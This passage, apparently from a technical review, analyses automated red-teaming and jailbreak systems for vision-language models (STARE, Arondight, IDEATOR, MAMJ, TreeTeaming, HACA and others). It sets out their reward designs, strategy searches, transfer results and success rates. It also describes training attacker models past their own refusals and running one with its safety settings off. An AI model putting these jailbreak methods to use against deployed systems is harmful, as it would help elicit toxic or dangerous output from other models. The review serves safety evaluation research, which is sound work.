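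The effect is again smaller under Perspective, where ART's "Any" rate was 17.95% and STARE's was 24.64%, a relative increase of 37% instead of 68%. STARE trained on Detoxify scores, so some of its advantage over ART may be specific to Detoxify.

Still, STARE provides stronger evidence than RedDiffuser that training a generator can work. Without the editor, the text is the same as in the plain-picture condition, yet the toxicity rate rises from 11.15% to 25.56%. Chance can't explain this increase, which is more than eight standard errors. Most of the full system's gain must come from mild continuations becoming toxic, since the refusal rate on LLaVA fell only from 6.2% to 2.3%.

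STARE also trained on 10,000 half-sentences, compared with RedDiffuser's 132, and used a newer image generator. Either difference could explain why its training had a larger effect, and so could the lower starting rate. One pass through STARE's training set with 32 pictures per half-sentence would take 320,000 queries.

### When toxic content forms in the picture

STARE's second contribution concerns the order in which a picture takes shape. Diffusion models settle the layout early and the fine details late. Savani and colleagues explain this with the ratio of signal to noise at each level of detail *k*:

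SNR = ((1 − *t*)/*t*)² · 1/|*k*|^α

Here *t* runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), and *k* is low for large shapes and high for fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy in large shapes, while noise is equally strong at every *k*, so large shapes emerge first. With α at 2, for example, a shape with *k* = 1 reaches a ratio of 1 at *t* = 0.5, while a detail with *k* = 10 reaches it only at *t* = 0.09.

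Mao and colleagues report that, in a trained generator, content that leads to identity attacks and threats forms early, while content that leads to insults and obscenity forms late. This pattern was weak in the untrained generator and became sharp only when they trained both the editor and the generator.

Their first evidence is a map of how sensitive each toxicity score is to each denoising step. They add a small random disturbance to a step, then its exact opposite instead, and average the difference between the two toxicity scores. As printed, this formula can't measure sensitivity. A random disturbance and its opposite are equally likely, so the true average difference is zero for every step. Either the researchers calculated something else, such as the absolute difference, or the maps show random variation.

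The second experiment doesn't depend on this formula and is much more convincing. Mao and colleagues switched off the trained generator's updates during steps 1 to 15, during steps 21 to 40, or during both periods, and measured toxicity again:

| Condition | Any | Identity attack | Threat | Insult | Obscene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full STARE | 31.36% | 6.14% | 4.38% | 15.95% | 29.73% |
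| Early steps off | 23.84% | 2.31% | 1.83% | 15.62% | 22.16% |
| Late steps off | 25.17% | 5.88% | 4.21% | 10.34% | 19.84% |
| Both off | 18.93% | 2.08% | 1.64% | 9.87% | 17.44% |

Switching off the early steps cut identity attacks by 62% and threats by 58%, but insults by only 2%. Switching off the late steps cut insults by 35%, but identity attacks and threats by only 4% each. The 62%, 58% and 35% drops are each more than three standard errors, even though identity attacks and threats are rare. If the intervention had only made the pictures worse, all the categories should have fallen by similar amounts.

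Obscenity fits the pattern less well. It fell by 33% without the late steps and by 25% without the early ones. Because obscenity accounts for most of the "Any" rate, the clean split between early and late steps applies to a minority of the toxic answers.

It is also unclear what replaced the missing updates. If the original generator's steps ran instead, the experiment isolates the effect of training. If nothing replaced them, the pictures would have lost much of their layout or detail, and the result would show less about the effect of training and more about which features of any picture matter for each category. With both periods off, the rate was 18.93%, below the 22.04% for edited text with an untrained generator. The lower rate hints that the pictures were damaged, although the gap is small enough to be chance.

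The split plausibly arises because the early steps determine who and what is in the picture, which matters for attacks on a group, while the late steps add the details that elicit a crude remark. Mao and colleagues have shown the pattern on only one generator, which they chose partly because its phases are easy to interpret.

STARE's training doesn't use the phases directly. Despite the "step-wise" in its full title, every step in generating a picture gets the same credit, based on the toxicity of the final answer. Savani and colleagues propose a more precise method that predicts the finished picture at each step and rewards the step for how much it improved the score. On ordinary image-quality rewards, this made training faster, and the early steps brought the largest gains. A red-teaming version would have to query the target about every predicted picture, which would multiply the number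 of queries by about 20, since STARE trains with 20 steps per picture.

The lay summary of *STARE* on the ICML website suggests that developers could use the phases to place defences at exact moments in the process. Only the operator of an image generator could do this. A VLM's developer receives a finished picture, usually with no record of how it was generated, and an attacker who runs an open generator has no reason to add such defences.

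### Transfer to other models

Mao and colleagues trained STARE only against LLaVA-1.6 and then sent the resulting pairs of text and pictures to other models. These are the "Any" rates under Detoxify, with the weight on CLIPScore at its highest setting:

| Target | Plain picture | DDPO | STARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6 (trained on) | 11.15% | 27.84% | 31.36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.29% | 17.65% | 21.47% |
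| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.63% | 14.12% | 15.82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.82% | 12.08% | 13.64% |

On each of the three new models, which have since been superseded, STARE had nearly three times the toxicity rate of a plain picture. On GPT-5.4, the difference was almost nine points, or about seven standard errors. STARE's lead over DDPO is less certain, at about two standard errors on Qwen2.5-VL and only about one on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

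The gradient-optimised images of 2023 and 2024 rarely transferred this well, probably because they relied on pixel patterns that only one model responded to. A trained generator draws scenes that other VLMs can also recognise. RedDiffuser's pictures also raised toxicity on models that were not used in its training. Some of STARE's transfer must come from the edited text, since any VLM can read an insult added to a sentence. The DDPO results suggest that the pictures also contribute, provided that this baseline leaves the text unchanged.

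Much of STARE's effect disappears when a tester uses the prompts from its training with a different image generator, which suggests that the effect depends partly on the trained weights. Mao and colleagues ran those prompts through FLUX.1-dev, another open generator, without retraining it. The "Any" rate on LLaVA-1.6 was 17.82%, compared with 31.36% for the trained generator and 11.43% for ART on FLUX.

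Both studies trained their generators by querying an open LLaVA model as a black box, and relied on transfer to attack other models, including commercial ones. The method would work the same way directly against a commercial model, but the hundreds of thousands of queries would be expensive, and the provider could notice the traffic and block the account.

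## How does one model write image-and-text tests for another?

RedDiffuser and STARE retrain the image generator, while other systems leave it unchanged and rely on the attacker model. Most of these other systems run the loop from the café example, but the attacker starts from a goal, such as getting a certain kind of harmful answer, instead of a half-sentence. The attacker writes the text prompt and the image description, then revises both after the target answers.

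The attacker can learn from an answer without training, by reading it and writing something different next time. Alternatively, reinforcement learning can adjust the attacker's weights according to the score.

### How Arondight rewards variety

In *Arondight*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to generate the text of the tests and prepared the pictures separately. They set out to cover 14 scenarios prohibited by OpenAI's policies, ranging from child abuse to legal advice. They generated ten harmful pictures for each scenario with GPT-4's image function before the test, so only the text adapts to the target's answers.

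The attacker π writes a prompt *x* after receiving an instruction *z*, and the target gives an answer *y*. Training maximises the average of this sum, where each β or λ is a weight:

φ(*y*) − β·KL − λ_E·log π(*x* | *z*) + λ₁S₁(*x*) + λ₂S₂(*x*) + λ_S·cos(I, *x*)

- **φ(*y*)** is the harmfulness score of the answer.
- **KL** measures how far the attacker has moved from the original language model. Subtracting it helps to keep the prompts readable.
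- **−log π(*x* | *z*)** is the entropy bonus. It is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write, so it rewards randomness.
- **S₁ and S₂** are novelty rewards. They measure the prompt's similarity to other prompts, by sentence meaning and by word vectors, with a minus sign so that similar prompts earn less.
- **cos(I, *x*)** is the similarity between the vectors of the picture and the text, which rewards text that fits the picture.

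The entropy bonus and the novelty rewards come from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which applied them to text-only models. The novelty reward for a prompt shrinks each time the attacker writes something similar, which discourages it from repeating a successful trick. Suppose the answer to one prompt scores 0.8, but the prompt has a similarity of 0.9 to earlier prompts, while the answer to another scores 0.7 and that prompt has a similarity of 0.3. With a novelty weight of 0.5, the first prompt's reward is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 and the second's is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. This addresses the repetition in Perez and colleagues' work, where 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the same word.

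Arondight's prompts scored 0.58 and 0.56 on two measures of diversity, compared with 0.24 and 0.18 for an ordinary red-teaming language model. But both measures calculate similarity the same way as the novelty rewards used in training, so the high scores partly show that the training worked as intended. An independent measure of diversity would be more convincing.

Arondight then pairs pictures and prompts at random, presumably within each scenario. With 100 prompts and ten pictures per scenario, this gives 14,000 pairs, which matches the test set size Liu and colleagues report. Random pairing partly defeats the purpose of the last reward, because a prompt that fits one picture may be paired with another.

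### What Arondight's 84.5% measures

Liu and colleagues' main result is an average success rate of 84.5% on a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. They call this a "one-shot" rate, meaning that each conversation had a single turn, but they ran each query ten times and kept the highest toxicity score. For each of the 14 scenarios, they calculated separate success rates from Perspective, Detoxify and human graders, and used the highest of the three. The 84.5% is the mean of those 14 rates.

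If every prompt had the same chance of success, a 17% success rate per answer would give an 84.5% chance of at least one success in ten answers. The chances surely varied between prompts, so the true rate for single answers is probably between 17% and 84.5%.

The rate also covers much more than toxic language. It averages 66% over the five scenarios the researchers class as highly toxic, such as violence and adult content, and 95% over the five mildest, which include legal, financial and health advice. Polite legal advice is very unlikely to score 0.5 on a toxicity classifier, so human graders probably identified most of the successes there. Qwen-VL, an open model, had a lower average of 56.4%. The gap was widest for political lobbying, where the rate was 15% for Qwen-VL and 98% for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues suggest that stricter political censorship in China may explain this difference.

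On GPT-4, a collection of text jailbreaks reached 33.5%, and an image optimised with the method of Qi and colleagues reached 8.9%. FigStep, which puts the request into a picture as text, reached 24.4%, calculated from its scenario rates because the paper seems to have swapped two of its averages. Arondight's lead is too large to be due to chance, but reinforcement learning contributed the smaller part of it. Arondight's rate fell to 34.2%, about the same as the text jailbreaks, when ordinary pictures replaced the harmful ones. With the harmful pictures and safe text, it was still 63.0%.

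Others can't easily check these results. *VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2025) left Arondight out of a comparison partly because Arondight's code was not public.

### Breadth and depth in IDEATOR

*IDEATOR* (2024) uses a VLM as the attacker, with no extra training. In the main experiment, a version of MiniGPT-4 attacks another copy of the same model, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generates the pictures. In the first round, the attacker receives only the goal. In each later round, it receives the previous picture and the target's answer, then writes an analysis of the answer, a new text prompt and a new picture description. The target sees only the latest text and picture, so it can't recognise a series of attempts.

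The number of rounds in one line of attack is the *depth* of the search, and the number of separate lines is its *breadth*. The full system uses a depth of three and a breadth of seven, which allows 21 queries per request. The researchers tested it on 100 AdvBench requests and checked the answers by hand, counting only harmful content that was relevant and actionable. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

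| Depth | 1 line | 3 lines | 5 lines | 7 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 round | 45 | 64 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 rounds | 55 | 76 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 rounds | 68 | 80 | 90 | 94 |

The table offers little evidence that reading the target's answers helps. With three queries, one line of three rounds succeeded on 68% of requests and three lines of one round succeeded on 64%, a difference well within chance. Seven fresh starts reached 85%, while three lines of three rounds reached 80% with nine queries. MiniGPT-4 may be too weak to work out why an attempt failed. If so, a stronger attacker would benefit more from revision.

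IDEATOR's 94% success rate equals that of Wang and colleagues' white-box attack on image and text, and exceeds the 68% for Qi and colleagues' image and the 66% for MM-SafetyBench. But the 94% counts a success if any of 21 tries works, and the paper mentions no repeated tries for the other methods. With one query, IDEATOR succeeds 45% of the time, which is below all three and only ten percentage points above the rate for plain requests.

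The average of 5.34 queries covers only successful attacks. If each of the six failures used all 21 queries, the average over all requests would be 6.3.

A smaller test used the 40 harmful instructions of Qi and colleagues. IDEATOR succeeded on all the instructions for identity attacks, the category closest to toxicity. The plain instructions succeeded 30.8% of the time in that category.

The researchers also sent the pairs they had made on MiniGPT-4 to three other models, all now old:

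| Target | Plain request | MM-SafetyBench | IDEATOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA (Llama 2) | 7% | 46% | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | 12% | 29% | 88% |
| Chameleon | 16% | 22% | 75% |

As with STARE, these pairs transfer much better than most images optimised with gradients. But the paper doesn't state how many saved pairs the researchers tried per request, so these rates may also count a request as a success if any one of many pairs worked.

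### How the outputs became a benchmark

The same researchers turned IDEATOR's outputs into a fixed test set, VLJailbreakBench. Gemini wrote 20 harmful requests for each of 46 subcategories, and filtering left 916. IDEATOR then searched for attacks on each request, and the researchers kept only pairs that had succeeded:

- **Base set:** MiniGPT-4 attacked LLaVA-1.5 with five lines of two rounds. The set has one successful pair per request.
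- **Challenge set:** Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its safety settings turned off, attacked GPT-4o mini with three lines of three rounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking later took over as the attacker. The set has up to three successful pairs per request.

The two sets contain 3,654 pairs in total. The researchers tested 11 models, including these six commercial ones in their versions of February 2025, all now old:

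| Model | Base set | Challenge set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.6% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.5% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1% | 19.7% |

Every pair in the challenge set had already succeeded once against GPT-4o mini, but more than a quarter failed when the researchers ran them again. The model's answers vary between runs, and the scoring may have varied too. Choosing pairs that worked on GPT-4o mini makes that model look worse than the others. It has the highest rate of the six models on the challenge set but the third lowest on the base set, so the ranking depends heavily on how the researchers built each set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest rate on both.

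The scoring isn't independent either, because Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking helped write the challenge set, judged all the answers and was one of the models tested.

All six models had lower challenge-set rates on hate speech, the topic closest to toxicity, than on average. The hate speech rate was 42.5% for GPT-4o and 10.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Attackers that keep what they learn

IDEATOR discards what it has learned after each request. Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, built a system called MAMJ that instead improves the attacker over many requests. It does this in two stages:

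1. **Instructions.** A language model diagnoses each failed attempt and then rewrites the attacker's general instructions in light of all the diagnoses. MAMJ keeps the new version for further testing only if it succeeds more often on the same requests.
2. **Weights.** With the best instructions fixed, the attacker makes four attempts at each request. GRPO, the training method that STARE also uses, makes the more successful attempts more likely.

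On GPT-4o, the untrained attacker succeeded on 35.4% of the requests in MM-SafetyBench. Better instructions alone raised this to 68.7%, training the weights alone raised it to 63.2%, and doing both raised it to 82.0%. The attacker had only two rounds per request, so these gains did not come from longer searches.

Cui and colleagues also reran IDEATOR with the same attacker model and image generator, and with three rounds per request:

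| Target | IDEATOR | MAMJ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.7% | 79.3% |
| Seed 2.0 | 62.9% | 83.0% |

The paper's abstract gives figures for MAMJ up to one point lower. With 1,680 requests, a 20-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. MAMJ trained only against GPT-4o, so its results on the other two models measure transfer. But its training requests came from the same 13 categories as the test requests. On a different benchmark, SafeBench, its lead over IDEATOR was 8.8 points (87.8% against 79.0%), although there was also less room for improvement.

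GPT-4o was both the main target and the judge. When Cui and colleagues had Seed 2.0 rescore the same answers, MAMJ's rate on GPT-4o changed by less than a point. The rate is therefore unlikely to be the result of one judge's quirk, but the two judges could share errors, as judge models often do.

Training took 7,680 attempts and improving the instructions took about 1,100 more, far fewer than the 320,000 queries needed for one pass through STARE's training set. Drawing the pictures accounted for about 97% of the estimated computation. Cui and colleagues looked through failed attempts and found that the target had usually refused and that few failures came from a badly drawn picture. They therefore expect little benefit from also training the image generator, but they didn't test this. STARE's results suggest that such training can help in toxic continuation.

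### When the attacker refuses

Safety training can make a model refuse to write attacks. IDEATOR avoids this with an attacker built on Vicuna, an older language model that is more permissive than Llama. VERA-V also uses Vicuna. But permissive models tend to be weaker, which IDEATOR lists as a limitation. Its challenge set needed a stronger attacker, so the paper used Gemini with its safety settings off.

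Training can also overcome a model's refusals to write attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-8B, a language model with ordinary safety training. They gave it a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output that contained no usable attack, which would include a refusal. Its success rate on the kinds of harm used in training rose from 34% to 85%. The experiment was text-only, but MAMJ uses a similar rule for image-and-text tests, giving no reward for incomplete output.

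### When it repeats itself

IDEATOR has no reward for variety and instead relies on starting several separate lines of attack to produce it. Nothing prevents two of them from using the same idea. Some newer systems plan their attacks using a library of strategies.

VERA-V builds variety into its training. For each harmful request, it trains an attacker to produce a whole distribution of paired prompts, one for text that will appear inside the picture and one for the image generator. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes the pair *x*, training maximises the average of:

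log P(harmful answer | *x*) + log P(*x*) − log *q*(*x*)

A black-box tester can't compute the first probability, so it uses a judge model's score instead. The second term favours plausible prompts. The third, the same entropy bonus as Arondight's, penalises an attacker that puts all its probability on a few pairs.

Liao and colleagues trained attackers for five steps on a sample of requests and drew 100 pairs from each. About 70% of the pairs succeeded. Their Self-BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical prompts, was about 0.44. They give no figure for another system, so it is hard to tell whether 0.44 is good. Self-BLEU measures wording rather than ideas, so an attacker could rephrase one trick a hundred times and still get a low score.

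Padmakumar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone made successful attacks slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Adding a diversity reward improved both variety and success in some runs, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Most of the variety in their system comes from the instructions, which combine many specific examples of each goal with many ways of presenting it. In earlier experiments with a single goal, the attacks were simpler and the attacker exploited flaws in the scorer more often.

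### When it drifts from the intended harm

An attacker can raise its success rate by gradually making milder requests. IDEATOR gives the attacker the goal only in the first round, so it adds a reminder of the goal to each of the target's answers before passing it to the attacker. VERA-V and MAMJ have the judge score every answer against the original request, so an answer to a milder question should score low. Arondight has a weaker safeguard. Its last reward ties the text to a picture of the intended scenario, but a toxicity classifier would give an insult a high score whatever the scenario.

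These measures don't remove the problem. Several published examples from VLJailbreakBench ask for a general account of how some harm happens, framed as fiction or research. A target model could answer at about the level of an encyclopedia article, and a lenient judge might still count the answer as a successful attack.

Drift can also make a target look safer than it is. In the study by Padmakumar and colleagues, a language model expanded each goal into detailed instructions and sometimes changed the goal's meaning. The attacker then pursued the altered goal while the scorer checked for the original one, and the measured success rate for some goals was zero.

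## How do the newest systems choose and combine strategies?

IDEATOR and similar systems revise a prompt until it works. Cui and colleagues point out that this changes the words and the picture but keeps the same overall strategy. The newest systems instead search over strategies, which are general kinds of attack that an attacker model can turn into a different prompt for each request.

This kind of search is useful because a model can resist one strategy and fail badly against another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of attacks on 20 models in *OpenRT*. Against Grok 4.1 Fast, one multi-turn text attack succeeded on 1.5% of harmful requests and another on 90.5%. A tester who had only refined prompts for the weaker attack would have thought the model very safe.

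*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a search maximising a single harmfulness score can keep selecting the same family of attacks. The system therefore needs a record of the kinds of attack it has tried.

### A grid of prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024), a text-only method, keeps this record as a grid. One side of the grid might list risk categories and the other attack styles, and each cell holds the best prompt so far for that combination. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the loop:

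1. Pick a prompt from the grid and, separately, a cell for the new prompt.
2. Generate a new prompt that fits the chosen cell.
3. Send it to the target model. A judge model compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew.
4. Keep whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer.

Prompts compete only within their own cell, so one very successful trick can't take over the whole collection. But someone has to choose the categories in advance, and the size of the grid limits how many prompts the search can keep.

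A full grid also doesn't measure attacks that fit none of its cells. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes this limit in its own grid, which combines five kinds of edit with five sizes to attack models that grade reasoning. Its coverage figure describes only those 25 cells, not all the ways such a model can fail.

### Choosing from a library of attacks

ARMs, an agent that Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings existing attacks on VLMs together in one system. Zhao and colleagues note that the agent connects to these attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give an AI model access to outside tools.

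Three of ARMs' developers also worked on a text-only forerunner. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, describe in detail how an agent can choose from such a library. For each test, a language model picks the next attack using three kinds of memory:

- the success rate, query cost and number of uses of each attack, along with the combinations that have worked
- similar earlier tests and the attacks chosen for them
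- the attacks already applied to the current test

A judge then scores the target's answer, and the result goes back into memory. A separate check replaces any test that has drifted too far from the original risk.

AutoRedTeamer also adds new attacks to its library. Another agent searches for recent research papers, writes code for promising attacks and tests them on a small set of requests. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent reworks it. The library started with four attacks designed by people, and the system added eight more.

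On 240 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-70B, an older language model, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% of the time. It used 14 model calls per request on average, plus 82 calls to develop the new attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo, which also maintains a strategy library, succeeded 67% of the time with 8 calls per request, after 60,000 calls of preparation. But on GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo did better, with a 76% success rate compared with 69% for AutoRedTeamer.

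AutoRedTeamer reached a 28% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues call this the only nontrivial result on that model, but a human-written jailbreak prompt reached 14% in the same comparison. AutoRedTeamer had that prompt in its library from the start, so choosing, combining and retrying attacks doubled the success rate of one existing prompt, a smaller gain than the paper suggests.

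The choice of attacks in the library had a modest effect. On Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate was 75% with only the four human-designed attacks, 78% with only the agent's own and 82% with both. If each test used all 240 requests, the 7-point gain from adding the agent's attacks to the human-designed ones is slightly under two standard errors.

### Growing a tree of strategies

AutoRedTeamer gets its new attacks from published research. In *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026), a language model instead invents strategies and arranges them in a tree. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim but targets text-only models and uses reinforcement learning to explore strategies.

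The root of the tree is the overall goal of getting unsafe content from the VLM. The branches are broad ideas, and the leaves are specific strategies. Each leaf records its attack success rate, how often the system has refined it, and its most common reason for failure. The model sees one example and writes three to six initial leaves.

In each later round, the system either refines an existing leaf or adds a new one. It makes this choice with a threshold τ that falls as the number of strategies N grows:

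τ = max{0.4 · (1 − N/15), 0.1}

The system refines the most successful leaf that is above the threshold and has been refined fewer than twice. If no leaf qualifies, the model receives the whole tree and adds a strategy that should differ from all the others, on an existing branch or a new one.

Suppose the tree has six leaves, so the threshold is 24%. The best leaf succeeds 45% of the time but has already been refined twice. The second-best succeeds 30% of the time and has not been refined, so the system rewrites it to address its most common failure. Once that leaf has also been refined twice, the system adds a seventh strategy if the other four leaves are below 24%. The threshold then falls to 21%.

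A second component, the actuator, turns a strategy into a test. It is a language model with 11 tools for generating and editing images. A checker rejects any test that doesn't carry out the intended strategy. When a test fails, another model classifies the answer, for example as a refusal or as not harmful enough, and the actuator revises the test, making up to five attempts.

While the tree grows, the system tries each strategy on a random 50 of the 500 requests in SafeBench, the question set from *FigStep*. The tree stops growing at 15 strategies, and the system then tests each strategy on its remaining requests. This produces at least 7,500 test cases, each with up to five attempts. A full run took an average of 11.75 hours per target model.

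### TreeTeaming's results on 12 models

TreeTeaming had the highest attack success rate on 11 of the 12 models tested, all of which are now old. The table compares it with the best other method on each model. Trust-VLM is an earlier red-teaming system, and MML and JOOD are jailbreaks that each use a single strategy. Trust-VLM's results come from its own paper and cover only five of the models.

| Target | TreeTeaming | Best other method |
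| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100.0% | 95.0% (Trust-VLM) |
| DeepSeek-VL | 98.6% | 83.3% (Trust-VLM) |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 99.0% | 98.7% (Trust-VLM) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.4% | 83.3% (Trust-VLM) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.0% | 50.6% (MML) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.4% | 50.8% (JOOD) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.0% | 81.8% (MML) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.0% | 44.2% (MML) |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 89.8% | 79.5% (JOOD) |
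| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.4% | 70.6% (MML) |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 97.8% (MML) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.6% | 60.4% (MML) |

TreeTeaming's leads on Qwen-VL and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are too small to distinguish from chance. Its strength is that it performs consistently across models. MML, by contrast, succeeded on 97.8% of requests to GPT-4o but on none to LLaVA-1.5 or DeepSeek-VL, because it only works on models that interpret altered images well.

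MML and the other fixed test sets had five tries per request, while TreeTeaming had up to five with each of 15 strategies. TreeTeaming's success rate rose as the number of strategies increased, so a request probably counted as a success if any strategy worked. If so, TreeTeaming had up to 75 tries per request, and an independent 2.7% chance of success on each would give a success rate of about 87%, close to TreeTeaming's rate on GPT-4o.

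On hate speech, the category closest to toxicity, TreeTeaming succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-4o and 54% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates measure harmful compliance, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

The paper also reports low "toxicity", which here describes the test inputs rather than the models' answers. Automatic checks classed 6.6% of TreeTeaming's texts and 9.9% of its images as unsafe, compared with 91.5% and 97.6% for HADES. A filter that checks text and images separately would therefore flag few of TreeTeaming's inputs.

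### How much the tree itself contributes

To test the tree, Li and colleagues replaced it with a flat list of strategies and kept the other settings the same. The success rate fell from 87.6% to 71.8% on GPT-4o, from 92.0% to 87.8% on Gemma 3 and from 96.4% to 94.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. With 500 requests, the drop is more than six standard errors on GPT-4o, about two on Gemma and about one on Qwen. But the search also involves chance, since a second tree for the same model would contain different strategies. Several runs of each version would show how much of the 16-point gap on GPT-4o comes from the tree.

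Other experiments suggest that turning a strategy into a good test matters more than finding the strategy. When the researchers gave the actuator a stronger language model, Qwen3-Max, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-235B rose from 76.4% to 85.2%. Giving the same model to the component that grows the tree raised the rate only to 80.6%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither change affected the rate by more than one percentage point.

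Strategies also transferred well between targets. A tree grown on DeepSeek-VL, a much weaker model, reached 81.6% on GPT-4o, 6 points less than a tree grown on GPT-4o. The finished tests from DeepSeek-VL reached 18.8% on GPT-4o. Part of that gap arises because the actuator could revise its new tests after seeing GPT-4o's answers, while the finished tests stayed fixed. Still, a tester could reasonably reuse an old tree on a new model, which cut the average run from 11.75 hours to 6.82.

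### Combining six strategies at once

Zhao and colleagues don't have a model invent strategies. They used language models to break published attacks into 30 small strategies, which they sorted into three layers for text and three for images, with five strategies in each of the six cells:

| Layer | Text | Image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | How the request is organised | How the picture is laid out |
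| Meaning | How the request presents its purpose | What the picture seems to be about |
| Symbols | How the words are written | How the pixels are altered |

Their system, HACA, uses one strategy from every cell in each test. A language model acts as the planner and chooses the six strategies from 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. It must choose text and image strategies that support each other within a layer, and avoid choosing a strategy that undoes one from another layer, for example by rearranging a picture so that its meaning is lost.

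General-purpose models then carry out the plan. A language model writes the text and a description of the picture, and FLUX.1-dev draws the picture. This avoids writing separate code for each strategy. The search stops at the first success or after ten queries.

Zhao and colleagues tested the layers by adding them one at a time, using 50 requests about illegal activities. They targeted the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which is now an old model.

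| Layers used | Attack success rate | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | – |
| Structure | 86% | 4.41 |
| Structure and meaning | 98% | 2.38 |
| Structure, meaning and symbols | 100% | 1.90 |

The jump from 8% to 86% probably overstates the effect of structure. The 8% matches the main results' rate for plain requests, which presumably had one try each, while the other rows allow up to ten. If plain requests succeed 8% of the time on average, ten independent tries could raise the rate to at most 57%. Structure would still add at least 29 points, which is a large effect.

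Adding the meaning layer increased the number of successes from 43 to 49, and then adding the symbol layer increased it to 50. One extra success is no evidence that the symbol layer makes an attack more likely to work, though the layer may reduce the number of queries needed.

The order of the layers also affects how much each one appears to contribute. Structure was added first, when the rate had the most room to improve, and symbols were added last, when it had almost none. The experiment didn't test meaning or symbols alone. A fairer design would remove each layer in turn from the full system and allow only one or two queries, so that the rates stay well below 100%.

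The planner also mostly reduces the number of queries needed. When the system picked strategies at random, it succeeded on 47 of the 50 requests with an average of 3.24 queries. With the planner, it succeeded on all 50 with an average of 1.90. The difference of three successes could easily be due to chance. Random combinations nearly always worked within ten queries, which fits TreeTeaming's finding that the choice of strategy matters less than one might expect.

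### Counting coverage

A structured search can let evaluators count what they have tested. HACA has a list of 30 strategies, and Zhao and colleagues report how often the planner chose each one on GPT-5. The search was much narrower than the list. The choices in each cell add up to 947 attempts. The planner chose 17 strategies at least 157 times each. It chose the other 13 a total of 35 times, and never chose six of them.

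The planner therefore concentrated on the strategies that worked, much like a search that maximises a single score. This suits an attacker who wants quick success, but an evaluator learns almost nothing about GPT-5's resistance to the 13 neglected strategies. Requiring a minimum number of tests for each strategy would fix this but would take more queries.

The counts also don't match the main test, which had only 350 requests. They imply 492 successful attempts, and because the search stops at the first success, these must come from at least 492 requests. The counts would fit all 500 SafeBench questions, since 947 attempts would then average 1.89 per request, close to the reported mean of 1.90.

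TreeTeaming has no fixed list of strategies, so the share it covers can't be calculated. Li and colleagues instead measure how much its strategies differ. They convert each strategy's description into a vector and average the distances between the vectors. The 15 strategies for GPT-4o had an average distance of 0.275, compared with 0.263 for a set of 15 published attacks. With only five strategies, TreeTeaming's average was lower (0.205 against 0.215).

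This only weakly supports the claim that the tree is more diverse than the published attacks combined. The measure compares descriptions, so, like Self-BLEU, it can count new wording as a new idea. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the images, and that the field has no established measure covering both.

The same weakness affects Wang and colleagues' comparison of attacks on GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI has since superseded. They define diversity as the average of this distance over all pairs of successful prompts, where **e**ᵢ is the vector for prompt *i*:

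1 − cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ)

On a text-based measure of diversity, IDEATOR scored 0.770, while Rainbow Teaming and the image attacks JOOD and CS-DJ all scored below 0.001. JOOD and CS-DJ scored low because they vary the picture but keep the text fixed. On an image-based measure, Li and colleagues found diversity scores of 0.405 for JOOD and 0.298 for CS-DJ.

Rainbow Teaming's score is more surprising because the method is designed to produce variety. It succeeded on only 0.5% of requests to GPT-5.2, which would be one success in a set of 200, too few for a measure that compares pairs of successful prompts. But HADES has a diversity score of 0.604 on the same model despite a success rate of zero, so the researchers can't have applied their definition exactly as written.

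A tester who wants to know how many kinds of weakness a model has needs to measure both an attack's success rate and its diversity, because an attack can score high on one and low on the other. The Mousetrap attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 with a diversity of only 0.174, while TreeAttack, a much more varied method, succeeded on 11%.

### Tracing a failure to a strategy

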